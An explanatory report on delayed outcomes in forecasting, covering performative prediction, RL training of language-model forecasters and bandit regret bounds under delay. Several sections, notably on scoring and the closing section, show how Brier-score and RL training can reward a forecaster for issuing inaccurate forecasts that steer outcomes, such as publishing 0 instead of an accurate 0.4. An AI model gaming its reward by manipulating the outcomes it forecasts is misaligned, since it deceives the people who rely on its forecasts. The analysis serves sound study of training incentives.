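# Delayed outcomes and the assignment of credit to earlier predictions

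## What happens between a prediction and its outcome?

In forecasting and machine learning, a prediction is a statement about an event that has not happened yet, usually the probability that it will. A prediction resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone records it. The resolution delay, d, is the time from issuing the prediction to its resolution. A forecast of tomorrow's rain has a delay of a day, while a bank that estimates whether a borrower will repay may wait years. Learning systems improve by comparing predictions with outcomes, so whoever trains them has to match each late outcome to the earlier prediction and decide how much credit or blame that prediction deserves. Researchers call this credit assignment.

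Assigning credit to a prediction gets harder when people read it and act on it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described, and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Machine learning researchers took up the subject much later, in a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In their opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

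### A forecast that lenders read

Suppose that a research institute publishes a forecast f of the chance that a certain firm will default on its debts within twelve months. Lenders read it. The higher the number, the more they charge the firm for credit, and the more likely the firm is to fail. The true chance of default is then

p = s + βf, with s = 0.2 and β = 0.5.

The stable signal s is the part of the risk that does not depend on the forecast. The feedback strength β is how far the true chance moves when the published forecast moves by one unit. Suppose s is 0.2 and β is 0.5. If the institute publishes 0.2, which would be right if lenders ignored it, their reaction raises the true chance to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the forecast is too low. If it publishes 0.4, the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the forecast matches the risk it helped create. Hardt (2026) studies this linear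 form in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* and gives the forecast that matches the true chance as s/(1 − β).

Influence is the change in an outcome caused by issuing one prediction instead of another. For example, publishing a default probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 might raise a firm's chance of default by ten percentage points.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a self-fulfilling prediction as one that causes itself to be correct, and a self-defeating prediction as one that causes itself to be incorrect. By that definition, 0.4 is self-fulfilling here and 0.2 is self-defeating. Many writers use the terms more loosely to describe the direction of a prediction's effect. They call a prediction self-fulfilling when β is positive and self-defeating when β is negative, as when a traffic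 forecast sends drivers onto the road it predicted would be empty. The paper also shows that no forecast can be right if a government prevents an outbreak after any forecast above one half but lets it happen after any lower one. The response jumps at one half, and the 1954 argument had to rule out such jumps.

How large is β in practice? The closest real counterpart to the example is the "going concern" opinion, an auditor's public warning that a firm may not survive the coming year. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, in *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, note that such a warning can lead lenders to withdraw credit lines or raise their rates. In their data, which cover 20,773 US firm-years between 2000 and 2014, auditors issued 1,535 warnings. Bankruptcy followed within a year in 282 of those cases, or about 18%, compared with about 1% of cases without a warning.

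Much of that gap may reflect auditors' skill, since they see confidential documents that lenders and researchers do not. Papakostas and colleagues estimated that a warning raises the chance of bankruptcy by 0.3 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on how much private information they assumed auditors have. If a warning raises readers' forecast of the risk by 17 points, β is very roughly between 0.02 and 0.6. So 0.5 is near the top of the plausible range, and its main advantage is that it makes the arithmetic easy.

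Credit ratings can affect outcomes in a similar way, often through contracts. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, cites a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's in which 87.5% of firms reported clauses in their financial contracts that depend on their rating. In Manso's model, either a lenient or a harsh rating can turn out accurate for the same firm, because each leads to borrowing costs that justify it. The linear example has only one forecast that matches its outcome because it assumes a straight-line relationship.

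### From publication to an updated model

Follow the forecast of 0.4 through an invented but ordinary year.

| Date | What happens | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The institute publishes its forecast | 0 |
| 15 April | A lender reads it and renews the firm's loan at a higher rate | 45 |
| 10 September | The firm misses a payment that it will never make | 193 |
| 10 December | The lender records a default | 284 |
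| 1 January | The institute updates its model using the recorded outcome | 306 |
| 1 February | The updated model issues its first forecasts | 337 |

The resolution delay of 284 days has three parts. For the first 45 days, nobody has acted on the forecast. The firm then takes 148 days to run out of money. The last 91 days come from the definition of default in the bank capital rules that the UK took over from the EU. *Article 178 Default of an obligor* counts a borrower as in default once it is more than 90 days late on a material debt, or earlier if the lender judges that it is unlikely to pay in full. After resolution, it takes another 53 days for lenders to see a forecast from a model trained on data that includes the case.

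If the firm had survived, d would have been a full year, because "no default within twelve months" can be confirmed only after the twelve months are over, while a default can be confirmed sooner.

The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out most of this timetable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment in the original setup has no memory and responds to each model as if that model were the first one deployed. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) drop that assumption in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* and let people adjust over time, so the data collected after a model is deployed also depend on people's earlier state. For the institute, this means that a default in September may partly reflect a rate that a lender set after reading last year's forecast.

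Forecasters also make new predictions before earlier ones are resolved. The National University of Singapore's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes a credit database that is updated daily and contains default probabilities for more than 90,000 listed firms. A service that published a twelve-month forecast every day would have up to 365 unresolved predictions for each firm it covered.

### Scoring the forecast

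To learn from the outcome, the institute needs a score. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (f − y)²,

where y is 1 if the firm defaulted and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecast of 0.4 followed by a default scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Had the firm survived, the score would have been 0.16. Neither number alone says much about the forecast's quality, since six in ten firms with a perfectly accurate forecast of 0.4 will survive. Training therefore depends on averages over many cases.

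If the true chance of the event is p and the forecast is f, the average score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's error. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. As long as p is fixed, a forecaster does best by reporting f = p. Scores with this property are called proper, and they are the standard way to reward honest forecasts. The property depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which, as Boeken and colleagues note, the computer scientist John McCarthy spelled out in 1956.

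In the default example, a forecaster can improve their score by giving a false forecast. The firm's chance of default is p = 0.2 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. Substituting this into the scoring formula gives an average score of 0.2 + 0.1f, and lower is better. The accurate forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24. A forecast of zero scores 0.20, even though the firm's chance of default is then 0.2 and the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. The false forecast scores better because it keeps the firm's credit cheap, which makes default less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

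If the stable signal is raised to 0.4, however, the best-scoring forecast becomes 1, which pushes the true chance of default up to 0.9. The Brier score rewards the forecaster for bringing about whichever outcome they can make closest to certain, whether or not it is good for the firm.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast does not score best. Under fairly mild conditions, the self-consistent and best-scoring forecasts almost never coincide. In their simulations with the Brier score and linear influence, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

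### Credit for accuracy and credit for influence

A predictor can now improve its score in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. In a training signal, learning corresponds to credit for accuracy, which rewards a prediction for matching the recorded outcome, and steering corresponds to credit for influence, which rewards it for changing that outcome.

If the forecast moved from 0.4 to 0.3 and the true chance stayed at 0.4, the average score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.25 because the new forecast is less accurate. But lenders react to the forecast, the true chance drops to 0.35, and the average score ends at 0.23. The lost accuracy raises the score by 0.01, and the forecast's influence on the outcome lowers it by 0.02. A training method that accounts only for accuracy will leave the forecast at 0.4, while one that also accounts for influence will lower it.

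The credit a model receives depends on how the outcome is used to update it. Retraining means fitting a model again to newly recorded data and putting the result into use. In ordinary supervised retraining, the institute pairs the firm's March accounts with the recorded default and adjusts the current model so that its output for similar accounts moves closer to 1. This calculation treats the default as a fixed fact. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) writes the full slope of the score as the sum of two terms, one for the fit to current data and one for the shift in the data that the model causes. Ordinary retraining uses only the first term. Including the second required a separate method, which estimates the shift from how the data changed across earlier deployments.

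Supervised retraining therefore gives forecasts credit only for accuracy. Their influence still affects the data, because firms with high published forecasts default more often. With these numbers, repeated retraining converges to a forecast of 0.4. It does not search for the forecast of zero, which would score better.

Reinforcement learning instead gives each of the model's outputs a reward and makes the outputs that scored well more likely. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, contrasts fitting outputs to labelled targets with raising the expected reward of whatever the model does on the way to its answer. No step requires the outcome to be independent of the output. If the institute's model publishes 0.3 for some firms and 0.4 for other, similar ones, the first group will have an average penalty of 0.23 and the second 0.24, and training will favour 0.3 even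 though 0.4 was exactly right. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a long delay does not prevent it, because d does not appear in the arithmetic.

The effect requires different outputs to lead to different outcomes, which does not happen in some systems. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment in which language models forecast real events before they happen, uses the negative Brier score as its reward and scores every attempt at a question against the same recorded result. Comparing those attempts with one another therefore gives no credit for influencing the outcome. Training could reward influence only through comparisons between questions, or if the system published each attempt to people who would act on it.

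### What can go wrong during the wait

While the forecast of 0.4 is outstanding, the outcome may be missing when training happens, the model may change, and other events may intervene.

Suppose the institute had retrained on 1 July. The firm was still paying its debts, so a careless data pipeline would have recorded it as a survivor, training the model to forecast less than 0.4. Leaving out all unresolved cases would be no better, because the only March forecasts resolved by July are the defaults. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) adds that the wait itself is informative. A customer who has not bought anything a week after seeing an advertisement is less likely to buy, and a firm still solvent after ten months will probably last the remaining two. Some outcomes never arrive, as when a bank turns an applicant down and never learns whether that person would have repaid. According to *A Temporal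 Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), estimates of a model's performance are only out of date when the delays and gaps are unrelated to the model and the outcome, but they are biased when what gets observed depends on either. The default example has this bias because defaults are observed before survivals.

The model will probably also change during the wait. With monthly retraining, the institute would have updated it nine times between publishing the forecast and using this firm's outcome on 1 January. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) distinguishes the arrival prediction, which a model makes when a case first appears, from a refined prediction, which a later version makes for the same case while the outcome is pending. By January the current model might give the March accounts a 0.55, but the lenders reacted to the earlier prediction of 0.4.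 Scoring that prediction evaluates a model that is no longer in use.

Other events during the year can also affect the outcome, and their effects can be mistaken for the prediction's. If the central bank raised interest rates in June and the firm lost its biggest customer in August, both would be confounding events of this kind. The record shows only that the firm defaulted, and we can't observe what would have happened to the same firm that year with a published forecast of 0.2. Even someone who knew s and β exactly could say only that the published forecast accounted for half of the firm's risk, compared with a forecast of zero. They still wouldn't know whether it caused this particular firm to default.

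## How do forecasting models train on outcomes that arrive late?

Developers can train a language model on real outcomes in two ways. In live training, the model forecasts events that are still undecided, and the developers wait for the outcomes. In training on past questions, they choose events that have already resolved, hide everything published after a chosen date, and have the model forecast as if it were still that date. This avoids the wait because the outcomes are already known.

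### A daily training cycle

*FutureWorld* trains live, on questions that should resolve the next day. Its software gathers candidate questions from 72 websites, and a language model removes those that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to check. About 2,000 usually remain each day, and the system keeps 500, spread across subject areas. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April.

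At 20:00 the model receives the day's questions. It must search the web at least once before it answers, and it makes four separate attempts at each question, each ending in a probability. The system saves every attempt to disk, including the searches, their results and the time of the forecast, and leaves the outcome and reward blank. At 20:30 the next evening, it looks up and fills in the outcomes, calculates each attempt's reward as its negative Brier score, and updates the model using the completed records.

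Keeping records solves the simplest part of credit assignment, which is matching each attempt to its outcome, however long the wait. The records also preserve the evidence available at the time of the forecast, which matters because a new search after the event would turn up the answer. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a live system designed around this problem. One set of agents searches while a question is open, and another turns the saved evidence into a forecast. Once the outcome is known, the developers train only the forecasting agents and can reuse the same evidence repeatedly.

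A single reward still has to cover a whole attempt, which may include several searches and a long chain of reasoning. *FutureWorld* applies the reward to everything the model wrote, but not to the search results.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

*FutureWorld* turns rewards into updates with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. Suppose the model's four forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens:

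| Forecast | Reward | Difference from the average of −0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

The update makes the reasoning that led to 0.6 and 0.8 more likely and the reasoning that led to 0.2 and 0.4 less likely. If the event had not happened, the update would have done the opposite, so the model approaches the right probability only over many questions with similar evidence. The length of the wait doesn't affect the calculation, because it was the same for all four attempts, as was the outcome.

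Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This can teach a forecasting model to treat unlikely events as impossible. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening, and the model might make two attempts, forecasting 0 and 0.1. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the forecast of 0 scores better by 0.01. One time in ten it does happen, and the forecast of 0 scores worse by 0.19. On average the forecast of 0.1 scores better, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so training favors the forecast of 0 because it scores better more often.

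In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% when training divided each score's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, compared with 7.9% without the division. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that, for large groups, the division has the same effect as training on the wrong probabilities. It divides the chance of each outcome by the spread of the scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a model's forecasts cluster around a correct 0.1, this moves the target to about 0.012. They and several other teams now subtract the average and skip the division.

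### What live training achieved

*FutureWorld* trained three small open models for eight days, then had the version saved on each day forecast the same set of next-day questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days. The Brier score improved, and so did calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen.

They also compared the untrained models with the final versions on questions in several formats, most of them new to the models. Scores out of 100 rose from 13.57 to 34.53 for one model and from 0 to 43.72 for another, and fell from 54.96 to 52.08 for the third. This is weak evidence of better forecasting, because the questions were deliberately easy and came from a single day, and the model that began at 0 had mostly failed to give its answers in the required format.

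EvoForesight's gains from retraining were steadier but small. Chen and colleagues trained one model to imitate successful attempts, first on 600 questions and then on an enlarged set of 1,000. Its Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 after the first round and to 0.630 after the second.

Even a one-day wait was too short for many questions. Over five days, *FutureWorld* could not retrieve an outcome on time for an average of 35.65% of its questions, or about 178 of each day's 500, because some events were postponed and some websites published results late. The system discarded the questions with missing outcomes. Waiting one more evening would have cut the missing share to 20%, and the project does wait that long when it is only evaluating models.

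Discarding forecasts whose outcomes arrive late wastes them and may also bias the training data. Government statistics often come out a day or more after the event, so the model trains less on them than on football results. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes exist, but the developers leave out the questions with late outcomes instead. They describe better handling of longer delays as "an important direction for our future work".

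### Training on events that are already over

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for outcomes by training on 5,120 past questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. For each question, they gave the model only news published by the forecast date and used a separate language model with access to later news to determine what had happened. The events resolved days to several weeks after the forecast date, but the reward was available as soon as the model answered.

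The team then tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated after the training period. Its average Brier score improved from 0.2472 before training to 0.1793 after. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the untrained model did barely better. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size, which scored 0.2111.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic reported a similar approach with a larger model and about 10,000 questions. Mantic's research agents gathered background on every question before training, and the model learned only to turn that background into a probability. It made eight attempts at each question, with the Brier score as the reward. Training raised its score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100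 means perfect foresight. The trained model scored slightly higher than the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training raised the same model's score by about 3 points instead of 7.

Mantic's result is harder to interpret because the test questions came from spring 2025, while the training questions ran until December 2025. The model may have learned something in training about how the world changed after spring 2025, which a forecaster at that time could not have known.

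Models can also practice searching for evidence when they train on past questions. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, combined 1,568 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can search the news as it stood on a past date. *AlphaBet* uses this archive to have a model forecast each event on an average of about four dates before it resolved. Each forecast is scored separately against the final outcome, so one event gives practice at both longer and shorter delays. Because the outcomes are already known, training on a forecast made months ahead would require no more waiting than training on one made a day ahead. The model's Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of these events have more than two possible outcomes, which makes the scores higher than those on yes-or-no questions.

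Delay can still distort the data. A question such as "Will this happen before December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, as with the firms whose defaults were known by July. Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in their test set by including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also found that models overfitted badly when trained on the same questions more than once, so they used each training question once, in date order. They call this "online" training, although the outcomes were already known.

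### Why past questions give no credit for influence

When a model trains on a court case from 2024, the court has already ruled, so the model's forecast can't affect the ruling. In the default example, this means β is zero for every forecast the model makes during training. If 40% of similar firms defaulted, a forecast of 0.3 is just less accurate, because no lender responds to it by offering cheaper credit, and training moves it back to 0.4. This holds whether the event took a day or a year to resolve.

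*Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model. This is true of the model being trained, but past outcomes may still reflect other people's forecasts. Polymarket's prices were public while its questions were open, and some readers may have acted on them. A model trained on those questions learns to predict outcomes that include any effects of earlier forecasts, but it gets no credit for causing such effects.

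The protection holds only while developers train the model on past questions. If they publish its forecasts and then train it on what happens next, the forecasts may have influenced those outcomes. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from deployed models, but their results do not cover it.

### Why live systems choose fast questions

*FutureWorld* and EvoForesight both use questions that resolve the next day. *FutureWorld*'s developers wanted frequent updates, and with a thirty-day delay their eight-day experiment would have ended before the first update. Chen and colleagues chose a one-day delay for EvoForesight so that they could evaluate models more often than a weekly benchmark allows.

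The choice determines which outcomes a model can train on: weather readings, match results and daily prices qualify, but whether a firm defaults within twelve months does not. EvoForesight ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, an outside leaderboard for events in the coming week, so its skill extends at least somewhat beyond the next day. Neither project tested whether forecasting skill extends to events months away.

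When developers choose questions that resolve quickly to get faster feedback, they also tend to choose events that a forecast has little time to change. In the default example, a lender took 45 days to read the forecast and act on it. Most events that resolve tomorrow will be over before anyone has responded to a forecast, although a widely read price forecast could move a market within minutes.

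### Did anyone see the forecasts?

There is no sign that anyone outside *FutureWorld* saw its training forecasts in time to act on them. The system keeps them on local disk until the outcomes arrive, and no step in the daily cycle publishes them. The model's search queries go to Google through a commercial service, but they are unlikely to affect the next day's weather. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from outcomes that arrive a day late, but it doesn't test whether the same training would reward the model for influencing outcomes if people were reading its forecasts.

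EvoForesight's forecasts reached outsiders when it competed on FutureX. But its developers describe training it on questions from their own daily generator and report no case of anyone acting on a forecast.

The closest thing to live training on published forecasts is UniPat AI's model EchoZ-1.0, which the company announced in April it had tested live on Polymarket (UniPat AI, 2026). *Echo*, an article from the AI news outlet Machine Heart, describes the model's questions, probabilities and results as publicly available. Some of the model's forecasts are for more than seven days ahead. It is unclear whether traders could see the forecasts while the questions were still open.

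EchoZ's rewards come from grading the model's reasoning against written criteria, such as how well it combines several causes, rather than directly from outcomes. UniPat AI uses outcomes to select the criteria, looking for ones that rank models in roughly the same order as their actual results do. If published forecasts changed events, this selection could in principle favour reasoning that produces influential forecasts, but there is no evidence that this has happened.

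Other ways to avoid the wait include rewarding a forecast for matching a later market price and, in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), having an agent revise its own written guidance while questions are still open. None of the live systems described here trains on outcomes that take months to arrive, and none is known to have rewarded a forecast for an outcome that the forecast's readers changed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes among the problems for future work.

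## Does delay prevent learning or only postpone it?

Researchers have worked out how delayed outcomes affect learners much simpler than language models. In most cases studied, a learner that receives outcomes late eventually makes the same choices as one that receives them immediately, but it makes mistakes for longer first. How much longer depends mainly on how the outcomes are generated and how many predictions are awaiting outcomes at once.

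### Bandits and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option only. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called arms. An advertiser choosing which advert to show faces this problem, as does an institute choosing which of several numbers to publish. The learner has to try each arm often enough to find out how good it is, without wasting too many turns on bad ones.

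Regret is the total reward the best single arm would have earned, minus the total the learner earned. If one arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, each use of the second adds an average of 0.1 to the regret. If a learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. If regret grows only like √n, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, from 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000. So delay prevents learning if it makes regret grow in proportion to n, and only postpones it if the average regret per round still goes to zero.

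Some learners can also see what the other arms would have earned, which researchers call full information. The institute has this under the Brier score if its forecasts don't affect whether firms default, because once a default is on record anyone can work out what a forecast of 0.2 would have scored. But if lenders react to forecasts, a different forecast might have changed the outcome. The institute then learns the reward only for the number it published, so it faces a bandit problem.

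### When the odds never change

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a general version of online learning with delayed outcomes. In each round the learner makes a prediction, and its outcome arrives some number of rounds later. At the end of each round the learner receives all the outcomes that are due, each marked with the round in which its prediction was made. Outcomes may arrive out of order.

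*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) defines delay as the number of predictions, rather than days, between a given prediction and its outcome. An institute that makes ten forecasts a day, each resolving after a year, has a delay of 3,650 and the same number of outstanding predictions. If it made only one forecast a year, it would have almost no delay.

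When each arm's rewards come from a distribution that never changes, delay adds a fixed loss of reward. An outcome from last year is then as informative as one from today, and the order in which outcomes arrive doesn't matter. The method of Joulani and colleagues therefore runs a learner built for immediate outcomes on delayed ones. It keeps a queue of unused outcomes for each arm. When the learner picks an arm, the method supplies an outcome from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the method plays the arm repeatedly in the real world until an outcome for it arrives.

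The ordinary learner works just as it would without delay, and the only waste is the repeated plays during the wait. The regret is therefore at most

regret without delay + the sum, over all arms, of Δ × G,

where Δ is how much less an arm earns on average than the best one, and G is the largest number of outcomes outstanding for that arm at any time. With two arms that differ by 0.1 and 3,650 outstanding predictions, the delay adds at most 365 to the regret. That amount never grows. Spread over ten years of forecasts it comes to 0.01 per forecast, and over a century to 0.001.

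### When the outcomes can follow any pattern

Delay does more harm when outcomes can follow any pattern, including one chosen to defeat the learner, because an old outcome may then be irrelevant to current predictions. Researchers call such problems adversarial, although an economy that keeps changing can cause the same difficulty without an opponent.

For this case Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the ordinary learner. When a forecast is due, the method uses a copy that isn't waiting for an outcome, or creates one if all are waiting. When an outcome arrives, it goes to the copy that made the forecast. Each copy therefore receives the outcome of its last forecast before it makes another, as it would if there were no delay.

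If at most G predictions are ever outstanding at once, the method needs G + 1 copies, and each handles about n/(G + 1) of the n predictions. If the ordinary learner's regret without delay is at most f(n), the total regret is at most

(G + 1) f(n/(G + 1)).

For the institute with ten forecasts a day, G is 3,650. If f(n) is √n, the bound is √3,651 × √n, or about 60 times the bound without delay, because each copy makes only one forecast a year and learns only from its own forecasts. Without delay, it takes 100 forecasts, or ten days, to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.1. With the delay, it takes 365,100 forecasts, or a hundred years, which is longer than most institutes last. Average regret still goes to zero, so the delay only postpones learning.

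With full information, a better method can't avoid this. As Joulani and colleagues recount, Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich introduced the idea of separate copies in 2002, for constant delays, and proved that no method does better in the worst case. The worst case is a sequence of outcomes that keeps to one pattern for 3,651 rounds and then changes, so each block is over by the time the learner sees its first result.

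In a bandit, using the copies leads to more regret than necessary. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019) reports that the best possible regret with K arms and a constant delay d grows like √((K + d)n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, compared with √(Kn) without delay. A single learner achieves the delayed rate by updating whenever an outcome arrives. If the institute can publish only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, it has eleven arms, and the delay multiplies its regret by about 18 instead of 60.

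The extra loss from delay can also grow more slowly under the Brier score when the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that for squared errors it need only grow like G log n, compared with √(Gn) in general. This helps little with 3,650 outstanding predictions, because G log n becomes the smaller of the two only after well over a century of forecasts, ignoring constants.

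Real forecasting probably falls between fixed odds and the adversarial extreme, and the institute doesn't have to know where. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that at first treats the odds as fixed. It mostly stops using arms that look worse, but tries them again occasionally. If their results no longer fit fixed odds, it switches to a method designed for adversarial outcomes. Its regret is close to the best possible in both settings. With fixed odds, the delay adds to regret roughly the number of outstanding predictions times the average gap between the arms, which improves on the 2013 result by a factor of about K.

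### When some outcomes take much longer than others

A few questions may take decades to resolve, and some never do, so the average delay can be enormous or even infinite. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, proved that the average is the wrong thing to look at when the odds are fixed. Write R for the usual bound on regret without delay, and d(q) for the time within which a fraction q of outcomes arrive. Up to constant factors, regret with delay is at most

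R/q + d(q),

for whichever q makes this smallest. Taking q as one half, the delay costs about a doubling of R plus the median delay, however slow the other half of the outcomes may be.

The same formula covers outcomes that either arrive on time or never arrive. Regret then rises from R to R/q, where q is the probability that an outcome arrives. *FutureWorld* lost 35.65% of its outcomes, which would raise a bandit learner's regret bound by about 55%, provided that lateness was unrelated to the outcome.

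Lancewicki and colleagues get this result from successive elimination, an algorithm that plays all the remaining arms in turn and drops one when another is better with high confidence. A popular alternative, the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, always plays the arm with the highest plausible value. With a constant delay of d rounds, UCB can play one arm for d rounds before any feedback shows that it is poor, then do the same with the next arm. Its extra regret can therefore be as large as K times d, compared with only about d for elimination. In a simulation with 20 arms, UCB did better at short delays, but elimination did better once the delay passed about 200 rounds.

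These results do not hold when the delay depends on the outcome, as in the default example, because the early outcomes are then a biased sample. Waiting for half of the outcomes does not prevent this bias, since the missing half may all be of one kind.

Lancewicki and colleagues deal with this by filling in each missing outcome twice, once with the worst possible reward and once with the best. Suppose that an institute has used each of two forecasting methods 100 times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and that 80 results are in for each. Method A has 50 successes and method B has 60. A's true average must lie between 0.50 and 0.70, and B's between 0.60 and 0.80, so the learner keeps both. Later, with 95 results in for each, A has 55 successes and B has 66. The ranges are now 0.55 to 0.60 and 0.66 to 0.71, and the learner can drop A. (The real algorithm also leaves a margin for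 luck, which would require more data.)

However, the learner has to wait for nearly all the outcomes. The fraction required is 1 − Δ/4, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other, so a gap of 0.1 means waiting for 97.5% of them. A long wait is sometimes unavoidable. The paper constructs two situations in which different arms are best but the early outcomes look the same, so no algorithm can tell them apart until the slow outcomes arrive.

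One experiment in the paper shows what can happen when a learner ignores delay. It used three arms over 60,000 rounds, and delayed the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures by 5,000 rounds. Ordinary elimination dropped the best arm and never tried it again, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. UCB favoured the wrong arms early on and never made up the loss. The algorithm that filled in the best and worst cases had lower regret than UCB. Delay prevented ordinary elimination from learning only because it made a permanent decision based on early outcomes, and it would have avoided this mistake by waiting longer.

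*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) brings the theory closer to forecasting with probabilities. It lets the learner choose any number in a continuous range, such as 0 to 1, as long as nearby numbers earn similar rewards. Delays that are fixed in advance then add roughly the square root of the total delay across all predictions to the learner's regret. The result wouldn't cover an outbreak that a government prevents only after a forecast above one half, because the reward jumps at one half.

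*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies options described by a list of features, where the outcome of one option also gives information about the others. If the delay depends on the option but not on the outcome, the reward lost to delay is about the same as for simple bandits. If the delay depends on the outcome, the loss also grows with the square root of the number of features, a tenfold increase for 100 features, because one missing outcome can distort the estimates for many options. According to the paper, nobody has yet worked out the adversarial version of outcome-dependent delay, even for simple bandits.

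### Outcomes without labels

In all of these results, the learner knows which decision produced each outcome. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that lacks this information and sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. An advertiser, for example, might see twelve sales today without knowing which adverts led to them.

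A learner that could only watch could not divide up the credit, a task the paper calls "hopeless". But a learner that chooses its own actions can play one arm for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving in that time come from that arm. Errors occur at the two ends, because some of the previous arm's rewards arrive after the stretch begins and some of the current arm's rewards arrive after it ends. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected error in the total is no larger than the average delay.

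With an average delay of 3,650 rounds, this simple bound guarantees an error of less than 0.05 in an arm's average only after 73,000 rounds, or twenty years at ten forecasts a day. The algorithm plays each arm for a stretch, drops the clearly worse ones, and repeats with finer comparisons. A sharper analysis shows that its regret is nearly the same as with labels, with an added term proportional to the average delay, but the learner has to know the average delay, or an upper limit on it, in advance. In simulations with two arms over 250,000 rounds, the algorithm's regret settled at a constant multiple of that of the queue method, which uses labels.

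Missing labels increase regret more when outcomes are adversarial. Thune and colleagues give a regret rate of √(dKn) for a harder version of the problem, in which a single reward can also arrive in instalments, compared with √((K + d)n) when outcomes have labels. With eleven arms and a delay of 3,650, the first rate is a little over three times the second.

A forecast can normally be matched to the outcome it predicted, but there is often no recorded outcome that shows the forecast's influence. If a year of gloomy forecasts made lenders more cautious in general, the extra defaults would come months later and be spread across many firms, and nothing in the record would connect a particular default to a particular forecast. To detect the effect, a learner would have to publish forecasts of high default risk for one long period and low risk for another.

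### Does the theory cover influence?

The theory fits well when a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. In the default example, publishing 0 gives an average Brier score 0.04 better than publishing the accurate 0.4. If the two forecasts are treated as arms, the firms are all alike, and lenders always react the same way, a bandit learner will learn to publish 0 nearly every time, without any model of how lenders behave.

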